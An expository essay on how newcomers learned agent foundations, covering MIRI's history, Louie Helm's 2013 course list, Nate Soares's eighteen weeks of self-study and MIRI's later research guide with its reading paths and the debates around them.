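# How newcomers were taught agent foundations: research guides, reading lists and explanatory sequences

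## Agent foundations and the problem of teaching it

Agent foundations is theoretical research on how an ideal or limited agent should reason, decide and keep its goals. An agent is anything that forms a picture of its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a chess program or a future AI system running a laboratory. Researchers study agents mainly through definitions and proofs, with the aim of making advanced AI safe. They don't yet have the theory of agents they hope for, which Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, compares to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which did the same for what computers can and cannot do.

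Altair sorts the attempts by their goals. Some people want to know what an ideal agent ought to do, others which systems count as agents, and others how to design an agent that is safe or limited in principle. The list of topics has also grown. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the wider field, includes abstractions and concepts under agent foundations, along with the older subjects of agency and decision theory.

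Agent foundations developed mainly outside universities, so it had no degree course or textbook. Most of the early work came from a small nonprofit in Berkeley, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### MIRI and its search for mathematicians

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and its first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he then decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe, which it called Friendly AI. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities and did outreach. In early 2013 it dropped the name Singularity Institute, cut back on outreach and took up mathematics.

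MIRI (2013) explained the choice in its strategy for that year. It divided the open questions of Friendly AI into "math problems", which could already be stated precisely, and "philosophy problems", which could not. It classed how to extrapolate human values as a philosophy problem and the Löbian obstacle as a math problem. The obstacle is that, because of a theorem in logic, an agent that acts only on what it can prove has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. MIRI hoped to eventually turn all the philosophy problems into math problems, much as Claude Shannon had done for information.

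There was also a practical reason. A mathematician with the right background can quickly pick up a precisely stated problem, and may enjoy it without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

MIRI badly needed people like that. At the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among its five full-time staff. Its five workshops that year brought in 35 researchers, mostly graduate students, postdocs and independents, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The workshops produced results and potential hires, but less independent work followed than MIRI had hoped. The most common complaint from the accomplished researchers it approached was that its work was not formal enough, or that following it took more effort than they wanted to make.

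MIRI also concluded that the most novel progress had come from people who kept the purpose, Friendly AI, in mind while they worked. If this is right, newcomers need to learn that purpose, and giving them a self-contained theorem to prove is not enough. The evidence is weak, however, because these people were largely MIRI's own circle and had worked on the problems longest.

The name "agent foundations" came later and helped distinguish this programme from a second agenda, on machine learning, that MIRI published in 2016. From 2017 MIRI put its main effort elsewhere. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team was leaving to work independently, because Yudkowsky and a senior colleague, Nate Soares, had grown pessimistic about such work paying off in the time available. By December MIRI (2024) described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public.

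Research in agent foundations continued. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, from the organisation Iliad, invited applications for a five-day conference in March 2026, the third in its series, with room for about 35 people. The organisers set that limit, so it doesn't measure the size of the field, but the field has never been large.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the central difficulty with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He presses buttons, sees pixels on a screen, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. Nothing in the game can affect his brain, so he never has to think about himself.

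Emmy is a robot trying to influence the world she lives in, and her own choice is a fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot carry an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can change herself, for better or worse. Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy an embedded agent and Alexei a "dualistic" one. They point out that the best existing theories of rational agency assume an agent like Alexei.

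In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average, or expected utility. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, and someone values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk carrying an umbrella at 8, and a soaking at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it is worth 8 whatever the weather, so the rational choice is to take it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences obey a few consistency rules behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. One of these rules is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Nate Soares calls expected utility the most expressive framework available for describing arbitrarily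 powerful agents, but grants that some people expect to have to abandon it.

Calculating the sum requires knowing what would follow from each action. Alexei can treat the game as a function and compare the outputs of different inputs. Emmy, however, may know herself so well that she is certain she will take the umbrella. The probability that she leaves it is then zero, so the usual formula for the chance of getting wet, given that she leaves it, is zero divided by zero.

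Expected utility also leaves open where the 30 per cent comes from. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, gives an idealised answer. Suppose a predictor has seen the digits 01010101 and must predict the next one. It considers every computer program that would have printed those digits, and gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If "print 01 for ever" takes 20 bits and "print 01 four times, then only ones" takes 30, the shorter program gets 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, and the predictor assigns a high probability to 0. When the next digit arrives, the predictor discards every program that got it wrong and continues with the rest.

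Marcus Hutter combined this method of prediction with reward maximisation and called the result AIXI. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. To choose an action, it considers every program that fits its history so far and gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff did. It then calculates the total reward it could expect from each action, up to some final step, if it chose the best actions from then on, and takes the action with the highest expected total. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate.

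No computer can run AIXI. Like Alexei, it stands outside the world it reasons about. It considers only worlds that are computable programs, and it is not computable, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI. Soares makes the same point about Solomonoff's theory, which describes ideal prediction only for a predictor outside what it predicts. Researchers are still working on the problem, and the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a paper on it by Cole Wyeth and Hutter himself, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

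A reasoner inside the world also has limited time to think. Soares illustrates this with a black box that has one input chute and two output chutes. A ball dropped into the box passes through a Rube Goldberg machine and falls out of one of the output chutes. A perfect reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box is uncertain about the world, but that uncertainty disappears once the reasoner learns which machine it is.

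A realistic reasoner might have the full plans of the machine and understand every lever, yet still be unable to work out in time where the ball will land. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory does not account for it, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. People face it when they read a long computer program without running it, and an AI system would face it constantly when reasoning about other software or its own successor. When Soares wrote the passage, around 2015, no formal theory of such reasoning existed. MIRI researchers published a substantial one, logical induction, in 2016, and it was on the list of topics for the 2026 conference.

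### Why nobody could write the syllabus

Researchers often describe agent foundations as preparadigmatic. The word goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used "paradigm" for what the members of a mature science share. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, defines a preparadigmatic field as one with no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Researchers in agent foundations still agree roughly on what they are puzzled about.

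Kuhn's idea of a paradigm was meant for the sciences, and it applies a little awkwardly to agent foundations, which looks more like mathematics. In *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature*, Alex and Elizabeth suggest a looser definition of a paradigm as a set of methods that people agree will solve problems. By that definition, algebra has a paradigm and agent foundations does not.

This makes a course hard to plan. In a settled subject, the planner can work backwards from what practitioners do. Engineers use calculus to work out whether a bridge will stand, so engineering students learn calculus first. Agent foundations has no equivalent calculation to work back from. Twelve years after MIRI's turn to mathematics, Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that researchers were "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". Nobody can say for certain which existing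 mathematics a newcomer will need, or whether the mathematics that matters exists yet.

Altair's own studies are a fair example of how people learn the field in practice. Altair works on problems and takes up a branch of mathematics only once it would have helped a few times already. The natural temptation, Altair writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, was to learn all of mathematics before starting research, which would have meant never starting. The rule led Altair to dynamical systems, the study of how states change over time. Altair had known virtually nothing about the field and still could not say which of its results would matter. Altair did not take up decision theory or game theory, despite calling them core topics of agent foundations. Another researcher following the same rule could end up studying quite different subjects.

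Agent foundations mostly requires turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out, and it is unclear whether this can be taught at all. Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, observed that people seem much worse at this step than at turning mathematics into working machines, which they do fairly well.

Some readers think the whole approach is mistaken. In a long reply to Altair's 2025 post, one commenter argues that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, that computation may be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat formal definition, and that nobody will find out whether agency is another without experiments. A second commenter responds by citing Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments, which all owed a great deal to armchair thinking. The first replies that experiments sorted the good armchair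 theories from the bad. That seems right about physics but less clearly right about Turing, who defined computation without relying on laboratory results. Either way, the field has no finished theory against which to check a reading list.

### Four things a newcomer might need

Teaching material in this field could supply any of four things: background mathematics, knowledge of the open problems, practice at research, and feedback from someone experienced. It could easily supply some without the others, and each guide, reading list and course since 2013 can be examined for which ones it supplied.

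A good textbook teaches background mathematics. A student who has worked through one on logic can follow the proof of Löb's theorem, but may have no idea why people worried about AI care about the theorem, what they have tried, or where they got stuck. MIRI had seen that without this knowledge of the open problems, people working on a neighbouring question for a mathematics journal could spend all day on something very close to its concerns and produce nothing it could use.

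Much of the work in agent foundations comes before there is a theorem to prove. Altair describes taking a muddled idea like "optimisation", proposing a definition, and testing it on awkward cases such as a ball rolling downhill and a bottle cap that keeps the water in. People don't learn to do this by reading about it, though well-chosen exercises might help.

Feedback from other people matters more in agent foundations than in most subjects, because experiments provide so little. Altair runs none, and says the nearest substitutes are searching for earlier papers and discussing ideas with other researchers. A commenter on Altair's agenda adds that good research depends on taste, and that no one really understands what taste is or how to get it. If so, a beginner is most likely to acquire it by having an experienced person point out what is wrong with a particular unfinished definition. A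 web page can give ten thousand readers the same list of textbooks with no extra work, but commenting on a beginner's work takes a researcher an afternoon each time, and MIRI had only one full-time researcher at the end of 2013.

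## The 2013 course list for Friendly AI researchers

In January 2013 Louie Helm, who worked at MIRI, posted *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion of MIRI's work took place. The list covered 22 subjects. Helm and several MIRI interns matched them to courses at four leading universities, among them Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and added online courses and textbooks. They had read nearly all the textbooks and many competing ones, but had taken only a few of the online courses. Helm presumed that the whole list, with its prerequisites, amounted to more than a bachelor's degree. One reader estimated it at roughly a double major in mathematics and computer science.

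### What Helm recommended, and why

The first subject is cognitive science, because the human mind is the only general intelligence anyone can study. Heuristics and biases, the psychology of systematic errors in judgement, comes second, so that researchers can learn to correct some of their own errors. Functional programming, discrete mathematics and linear algebra follow.

Helm compared the next three subjects to learning to read, with set theory as the words, mathematical logic as the sentences and the design of algorithms as the paragraphs. He valued set theory more for its history than for its theorems. Mathematicians had tried to capture an intuition in axioms, found problems with them, and fixed them. People in agent foundations hope to do the same with the idea of an agent.

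The next courses cover numerical analysis, computability and complexity, quantum computing, parallel computing and automated program verification. Helm included quantum computing because the universe runs on quantum physics, so anyone who wants to know what can be computed efficiently, even in principle, has to understand it. Program verification means using a computer to prove that a program meets its specification. Helm included it because large unverified programs are reliably full of errors, and errors in an AI's design could cause a disaster.

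Artificial intelligence comes eighteenth on the list, after three courses on probability and one on machine learning. Helm warned that AI textbooks contain no general theory of intelligence, and that the student would have to go back to mathematics and help build one. The last four subjects are incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a system is consistent, it can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Helm expected that an AI that repeatedly rewrote itself would need some way around these theorems. He thought metamathematics, the study of whole mathematical systems from outside, was the obvious first place to look for one, though not the whole answer.

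Model theory studies which structures make a given set of statements true. Helm justified it by joking that when somebody solves the problem of self-reference, a person at the next desk will admire the solution as a nice bit of model theory. Category theory, which compares structures across different branches of mathematics, "could hold the keys" to importing useful tools. Helm could give firm reasons for the elementary courses, but he was mostly guessing about the advanced ones, which were closest to MIRI's research.

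He also recommended some reading outside the curriculum, including Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, known as the Sequences, more than thirty MIRI papers, and Hutter's book on AIXI. He ended by suggesting formal epistemology, game theory, decision theory and deep learning, without naming a book on any of them. Decision theory's place there is odd, since Helm named it in his introduction as one of the main areas in which the theory was still missing.

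### A mathematics problem that was still philosophy

Helm had at first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem, but he now thought it was mostly a mathematics problem, because nobody had yet formalised and solved most of the theory of self-reference, decisions and general AI. He told people who asked how to prepare, "Go study math and theoretical computer science."

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had earlier told someone that most of the open problems Yudkowsky was about to publish were still philosophy, which seemed to contradict Helm. He explained in the comments that MIRI was contrasting mathematics with programming. It still meant to turn the philosophy into mathematics and expected to need some new mathematics to do it, so it was looking for great mathematicians and did not need great programmers at this stage.

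Muehlhauser named formal epistemology as the field that practices turning philosophy into mathematics. But he and Helm had found no standard class or textbook on it that they could strongly recommend, so they left it off the list. That is a large gap, because by his own account most of the problems still had to be turned into mathematics. A student could finish all 22 subjects with very little practice at this.

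Muehlhauser originally wrote that the work would need "new fundamental math". One commenter asked him to stop saying this, arguing that modern mathematics can already express most problems and that people so confused about a subject can't know whether it needs something as basic as the invention of category theory. The commenter still thought it made sense for mathematicians to work on the problem, because only a mathematical theory would be accurate enough and other people were unlikely to produce one. Muehlhauser agreed and deleted the word "fundamental".

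Helm also used the list to recruit. He asked anyone who already knew most of the material to write to him or to Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's project manager. He wrote that such people might not feel special in a top mathematics department, but MIRI rarely heard from them. One reader who knew most of the mathematics and part of the computer science asked whether to write at once or study the rest first. The reader was told to write at once, because early guidance could direct the remaining study even better than the list did.

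### Objections from readers

The list omitted game theory (the study of how agents choose when the outcome depends on one another's choices), social choice (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision) and mechanism design (how to set rules so that self-interested agents produce a good result). One commenter objected that all three would be crucial for an AI that met other agents or tried to aggregate human preferences, and recommended four textbooks. Others agreed, and nobody defended the omission.

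The longest argument was about programming. An imperative program is a series of commands that change stored data, while a functional program calculates results from inputs and avoids such changes. Helm had written that imperative languages can't be efficiently checked by machine for safety or correctness, and that he hoped the first self-modifying AIs would be written in functional ones. A commenter called this ideology, saying that there is no sharp line between the two styles and that a language's complexity and the quality of its type system matter more for proving things about programs.

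Helm replied that students usually take plenty of imperative programming courses and no functional ones, so recommending a functional course would only balance their training. This is a reasonable defence of the course, but not of the claim about machine checking. Dozens of comments followed, including a story about a faulty document parser, and hardly any concerned Friendly AI.

A computer science graduate who had skipped most of the listed computing courses doubted that anyone needed more than a cursory knowledge of them yet. This reader proposed replacing one or more of them with cryptography, where researchers have long tried to prove that systems are secure against a clever opponent. The reader argued that cryptography was the closest existing thing to a provably Friendly AI, and that it would show students how far thousands of mathematician-years of effort had got. This may have been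 the best of all the suggestions, because cryptography gives practice in defining a vague property like "secure" precisely enough to prove something about it.

Another reader wanted researchers to study what human values are and how the brain implements them. Helm said he would have recommended plenty of philosophy and psychology if most of the courses weren't "so horribly wrong". He and Muehlhauser had searched the university catalogues and found only a few acceptable courses. He added that they were unhappy about having to send people to a blog for philosophy and knew it made them look crazy to outsiders.

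Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, rejected the whole curriculum. He argued that no known method of controlling an AI's motivation stays stable once its goals are abstract enough to drive a general intelligence. He expected real systems to be governed by huge numbers of weak constraints acting together. He thought such a system might well be friendly and stable, but that mathematics was of no use because nobody could ever prove it. The large neural networks that came later look more like Loosemore's picture than like a verified program in a functional language. Mathematics could still help people understand them, since a theory can explain a kind of system without proving that each example of it is safe.

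When asked why he had chosen a discrete mathematics textbook with terrible reviews on Amazon, Helm recalled that the person who suggested it had thought its impenetrability was an advantage, because they assumed most readers of the list would be geniuses. Someone answered that clever people also learn more by starting with easier books. Another reader pointed out that the book was wordy and clear.

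### Nate Soares's eighteen weeks

The list's best-known reader was Nate Soares, who later said it had started him on the path to becoming a MIRI researcher. In the summer of 2013 he was 23 or 24 and worked as a software engineer at Google. He had degrees in computer science and economics and had taught himself the functional language Haskell. He had taken two university mathematics courses outside the computer science department, multivariable calculus and real analysis, but had never formally studied mathematical logic.

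Soares's *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014) details what he did next. Between 11 August and 12 December he read seven textbooks, five to the end, in slightly less than 500 hours. He studied for 30 to 40 hours in a normal week, and for 5 to 15 in November, when he was also writing a novel. On weekdays he fitted his studying around a full-time job, with an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three or four hours in the evening.

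He began with cognitive science and heuristics and biases, as Helm had, and later judged that neither had much to do with MIRI's current research. He then studied category theory, set theory, model theory, computability and logic, and read half a book on provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. He skipped around the list and took suggestions from people close to the research. The seven books covered about a third of Helm's subjects.

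Soares read, did the exercises, and rewrote the hard parts in his own words. If he couldn't solve an exercise, he left it for a while, then restated the problem and everything relevant to it. If that failed, he at least knew what to ask on a mathematics question site. He reviewed each book publicly on LessWrong while starting the next. He also summarised two MIRI papers, and found that summarising papers helped him a lot to remember the material and notice what he had glossed over.

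The reviews were useful criticism of the list itself. In *Book Review: Naïve Set Theory* (2013), Soares reported that Paul Halmos's short textbook, written in 1960, took about a week and was dated. He guessed that set theory mattered less to the research than logic, model theory and provability, so a basic book was probably enough.

Soares had trouble with model theory. In *On learning difficult things* (2013), written about ten weeks in, he describes finishing a chapter of the recommended textbook and finding that it had made no sense at all. He needed about three passes through each chapter. On the first, he could check every step of a proof without understanding where it was going. On the second, he understood what the theorems said, but they still seemed to come in random order. On the third, he saw what problem each theorem solved, and the next chapter then began to look like a natural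 continuation.

He spent only 30 to 50 per cent of his planned study time for this book actually studying, compared with his usual 80 per cent or so. Writing long explanations of the theory in a text file helped, and exercises he couldn't start sometimes became easy once he had done this.

He stopped partway through the book and switched to *Computability and Logic*, which Muehlhauser had recommended but was not on Helm's list. It starts with how to count infinite sets and works up to a proof of Löb's theorem, the result behind the Löbian obstacle. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can already prove the statement itself. An agent therefore can't adopt a general rule of trusting whatever its own proof system proves.

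*Book Review: Computability and Logic* (2013) concludes that five of the book's chapters would have made model theory quite a bit easier to learn, and that MIRI should add the book to the list. Soares was the sort of bright, determined reader for whom Helm's adviser had favoured hard books, but he still lost weeks because he didn't have an easier one. Looking back, he thought the struggle had been an efficient way to learn logic and model theory together, but he wouldn't have wanted anyone else to go through it.

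He lost the most time getting stuck on trivial mistakes, such as misreading a symbol, which somebody looking over his shoulder could have corrected in ten seconds. Online forums were little help, because he had to explain the whole context before he could ask. His main advice was to study with a friend, though he hadn't managed to find one to study with himself. He said the friend need not know more than you do, as long as they make different mistakes.

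The pace had other bad effects. He lost a little weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep, and his performance at Google slipped from "exemplary" to "good".

### From the textbooks to a job

In December 2013 MIRI invited Soares to the first two days of a workshop on logic, probability and reflection, and said he could stay longer if it went well. He stayed and helped Benja Fallenstein find a result on tiling agents, which can reliably approve successors similar to themselves. They called the result Fallenstein's monster. It was an inelegant formal system that avoided a weakness in an earlier partial solution to the Löbian obstacle.

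In January MIRI made him a research associate, which at the time meant an unpaid collaborator, and he kept his job at Google. He joined full time on 1 April 2014. About a year after the original post, he reported having written twelve papers, nine as primary author. In June 2015 he succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director.

So a programmer with a good but incomplete background could catch up with current research on at least one of MIRI's problems in eighteen weeks of spare time. Most mathematicians would be surprised if this were possible in their own fields. It was probably possible partly because there was so little to catch up on. MIRI had only just begun to write up its work on tiling agents, and someone who understood the logic could get to the open questions by reading a few papers.

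Nobody counted the people who started the list and gave up, so Soares's success doesn't show how likely other readers were to succeed. A sixteen-year-old commenting on his review of *Computability and Logic* asked whether school mathematics was enough preparation, and Soares said it definitely was. Another reader, who had borrowed the book and had the same advice to do the exercises, replied that the first chapter was clear but even its first exercise was impossible.

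It is also hard to say how much of Soares's success was due to the list. The book that suited him best came from Muehlhauser, and Soares acknowledged that showing his competence and drive to the right people had played a part. He then spent several days working with MIRI's researchers, at a time when MIRI was looking for more. A reader who did the same studying without catching MIRI's attention would have learned the logic but had no one to try out ideas with.

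In late 2014 MIRI announced that a new research guide by Soares would replace Helm's list, which Soares had criticized. The guide dropped many of the old recommendations, including functional programming and quantum computing.

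## MIRI's research guide, 2014 to 2022

MIRI published Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* on 6 November 2014 and promised to update it regularly as new lines of research opened up. Soares also posted it on LessWrong, where he asked people who planned to work through it to tell him, and offered them guidance and encouragement.

He wrote the guide for students wondering what to study and for professionals from other fields. He advised seasoned mathematicians and AI researchers to skip it and go straight to MIRI's papers. Everyone else was to start with textbooks on a few basic subjects. The 2014 version listed four subjects: set theory, computability and logic, probability theory, and probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams showing which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others. Reading paths for six research topics came next, followed by some optional mathematics.

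Soares gives chapter ranges for a few of the textbooks. On the current page, he assigns eighteen chapters of one basic textbook, four of another and five of a third. For the provability logic textbook in the decision theory path, he tells readers to read five chapters, and four more "if enthusiastic".

Soares advises readers to learn the basics, choose one topic, study it in depth, and then try to contribute to it, rather than work through the guide in order. They can skip what they know, change topics if they get bored, and replace or drop any textbook they dislike. "Please do not grind away for the sake of grinding away," he writes. He had himself lost weeks the autumn before to a model theory textbook that he never finished.

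### The six research topics

The path on realistic world-models deals with how an agent could learn about a universe that contains it, and how its goals could refer to what it has learned. Soares asks the reader to imagine caring only about diamond, which is carbon atoms each bonded to four others. AIXI represents the world as a computer program. Even if that program predicted every observation perfectly, nobody would know how to work out from it how much diamond the world contained.

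One paper on this path, by Peter de Blanc, is about what happens when an agent improves its model of physics. An agent whose goal is to make things out of carbon atoms may discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. If nothing in its new model matches its old definition of carbon, it may start behaving strangely and look for the "true carbon". The path also includes Alex Altair's introduction to Solomonoff's theory.

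Soares introduces decision theory with a few lines of code. A universe program contains an agent program, which can output One, Two or Three. The outcome is low for One, medium for Two and high for Three. The agent outputs Two because it wrongly believes that Two leads to the high outcome. The task is to write a procedure that takes both programs and identifies the best action available to the agent.

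The answer is obviously Three, but finding it by trying each action in turn is harder than it seems, because the agent is a fixed program inside another fixed program and always outputs Two. Asking what would happen if it output Three means asking what would happen if a program did something it doesn't do. A person can read the answer off the table in this tiny universe, but nobody had a satisfactory general rule for constructing the imaginary case, even with unlimited computing power. Emmy had the same problem with the umbrella. The decision theory path is the longest, with textbooks on decision theory, game theory and provability logic and more than a dozen papers and blog posts.

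Vingean reflection is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself, whose exact actions one can't predict. The 2014 version called the topic "tiling agents". Readers learn some formal logic and then work through papers on the Löbian obstacle, which comes from an agent trusting its own reasoning too little, and on the opposite danger of trusting it too much.

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Soares wrote that research on corrigibility was so new that anyone could catch up by reading a paper or two.

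Value learning is the problem of getting an AI to learn what people want. If its programmers train it on scenes of happy people labelled "good" and scenes of sad people labelled "bad", it may conclude that people value smiling human shapes, and build lots of tiny animatronic ones. The system therefore has to notice what its examples left out and ask about it. But it mustn't spend three weeks on trivial questions, such as whether people still matter at a different altitude or when the wind is blowing, because the operators may have stopped paying attention by the time it asks the important one.

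The optional subjects are discrete mathematics, linear algebra, type theory, category theory, topology, computational complexity and program verification. Soares recommends them as often useful in new research, though a reader can understand MIRI's work without them.

### From the first textbook to the last paper

Logical uncertainty has one of the more manageable reading paths, so it gives a fair idea of how much work is involved. The problem is how to assign probabilities to things one could work out in principle but hasn't, such as what a black box will do when one knows how the Rube Goldberg machine inside it is built.

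The path begins with the first few chapters of *Probability Theory* by E. T. Jaynes, who treats probability as an extension of logic. Soares suggests adding chapters 1, 5, 6 and 9 of William Feller's standard textbook, which cover sample spaces, conditional probability, some common distributions, and expected values. Five papers follow.

"Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty", by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, introduces the problem and explains why MIRI cares about it. The 2014 version of the guide had no such introduction and began with Haim Gaifman's much older paper "Concerning Measures in First-Order Calculi".

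Gaifman assigns probabilities to the models of a formal system. A model is a complete way things could be, in which each sentence is either true or false. The probability of a sentence φ is the total probability of the models in which φ is true. If φ implies ψ, then ψ is true in every model in which φ is true, so ψ is at least as probable as φ.

Gaifman's approach gives every theorem a probability of 1, however long its proof. For example, the axioms of arithmetic determine whether the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7, so the claim that it is a 7 is true in all the models or in none, and its probability is 1 or 0. But someone with no time to calculate the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory that could account for that estimate, and Soares recommends Gaifman mainly for the history and for a sense of the difficulties.

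The next paper, "Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic", by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, assumes infinite computing power and many levels of halting oracles. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. Soares includes the paper because seeing what is possible with infinite computing power helps locate the hard questions.

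Abram Demski's "Logical Prior Probability" comes closer to something a computer could do, because it describes a prior (a set of probabilities held before seeing any evidence) for logical sentences that a program can approximate. MIRI followed this approach because refining such an approximation looks very much like reasoning under logical uncertainty. The last paper, Paul Christiano's "Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics", adds some early practical considerations and a few open problems.

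In 2013 Soares averaged about 70 hours per textbook. At that rate, someone who needed a logic textbook and parts of Jaynes and Feller might start on the papers after 100 to 200 hours, which is very little time to reach the edge of a research problem.

MIRI never added logical induction, the most important result on the subject, to the guide, so the path still ends with Christiano.

### Two ways into MIRI

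In the 2014 version, Soares described what was perhaps the shortest path to a job. A reader would study the materials and go a few times to the nearest MIRIx workshop (a local event run with MIRI's support). They would then attend one or two of MIRI's own workshops and show that they could contribute.

He later described two routes. One was to attend a MIRI workshop and get to know the team in person, although workshops were often far apart and had limited places. The other was to make progress independently and tell MIRI about it. The fastest way to do this was to find an open problem on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for MIRI's kind of research, solve it and post a link to the solution. Soares warned that posts there could be quite opaque, because researchers who already understood each other used the forum to discuss unpolished partial results.

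The guide set out the open problems much better than Helm's list did, but it offered less help with practising research or getting feedback on it. MIRI had an online form for people who wanted input on their work, and Soares had made his offer on LessWrong, but otherwise a reader might study for months before an experienced researcher saw any of their writing.

### What the guide left out, and why

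When readers asked about the missing subjects, Soares explained that Helm had made the earlier list before MIRI turned to technical research, choosing subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI. Soares had listed only what was "directly necessary" for understanding the research MIRI was doing at the time.

Much of Helm's list therefore disappeared, including the recommendations on algorithms, numerical analysis, parallel computing and machine learning, and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. *Computability and Logic*, which Soares had wanted MIRI to add, replaced three textbooks on logic and computation. Jaynes's book and a textbook on graphical models replaced two probability textbooks, though Feller's remained as extra reading for logical uncertainty. Several books on thinking and rationality moved to the introduction of a planned ebook of Yudkowsky's Sequences.

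The LessWrong copy of the guide still listed two chapters of Chang and Keisler's *Model Theory*. Soares called the book "unnecessarily brutal" for the purpose and told a reader that Herbert Enderton's introduction to logic, listed on MIRI's own page, was enough. When someone else suggested Judea Pearl's *Causality*, he declined because it was dense and the graphical models textbook already covered most of what people needed.

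Building the guide on the prerequisites for MIRI's current research was a sensible way to shorten the list, but it also made the list go out of date faster, because those prerequisites change whenever the research does. Linear algebra, by contrast, will be useful whatever MIRI works on.

### The argument over the AI textbook

The 2014 version contained no AI textbook. Soares said that knowing what modern AI could do was nice but had little relevance to the open problems. One commenter, who was trying to write a general AI at home in their spare time, found that extremely hard to take seriously.

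The commenter argued that every real AI program simplifies the theory behind it to make the calculations possible, and that the theory is useless if those simplifications break the assumptions that made it safe. Researchers therefore needed to know which simplifications people make, and should at least read *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The commenter added that amateurs writing AI code at home were MIRI's nightmare, and that MIRI should be worried that one who cared enough to follow its work found it worthless.

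Soares answered with an analogy to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly. It would follow every possible line of play to the end of the game, then work backwards, assuming that each player always chose the best move. No computer could finish the calculation, but his description defined perfect play, and he didn't need to know the game-playing tricks of 1950 to write it. Building a machine that beat Garry Kasparov took almost another half century and a great deal of practical knowledge. Soares thought Friendly AI hadn't yet reached the stage that chess reached in 1950, because nobody could define "friendly" well enough to write even an impossibly slow program for it.

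The analogy supports Soares less than it seems to, because Shannon worked on the ideal and the approximation together. Most of that paper covers practical matters, such as how to score a position roughly and which moves to examine.

The commenter then made a similar point, drawn from the opening chapters of the textbook. If a program is looking for a route to a goal k steps away, with b choices at each step, searching forward from the start means examining about b^k possibilities. Searching from both ends until the two searches meet means examining only about 2 × b^(k/2). With ten choices at each of six steps, that is 2,000 possibilities instead of a million. The commenter thought MIRI should likewise work forward from theory and backward from designs that people could build.

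Soares took this as a claim that search algorithms matter for Friendly AI, and couldn't see why they would matter more than physics. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, explained that it was an analogy about how to do research. He pointed out that Shannon knew chess has two players who take turns moving pieces on a board. If Shannon had instead looked for a way to win any game, including football, tag and twenty questions, he probably wouldn't have found anything useful.

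Sotala also imagined MIRI working for years within expected utility theory while practical AI researchers discovered that the theory described decision-making badly and found a better one. If MIRI ignored their findings, it would waste all its own effort. Soares had told another reader that he put the chance of expected utility proving inadequate at roughly 15 per cent.

Sotala sympathized with both sides, and Soares accepted part of the argument. He agreed that anyone working on Friendly AI must understand computation, but he thought a textbook on modern AI was more like a manual for a 1950s programming language than like the rules of chess. He also granted that other approaches would use modern AI much more, and said that MIRI couldn't try everything with three full-time researchers.

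Sotala's point about chess is the hardest in the exchange to answer, because chess had agreed rules and Friendly AI did not. Another commenter told a story that supports it. A friend in graduate school had written down axioms for an idealised version of some physics problems and shown that the resulting system had many useful properties. The friend's adviser then pointed out that only the trivial theory satisfied the axioms.

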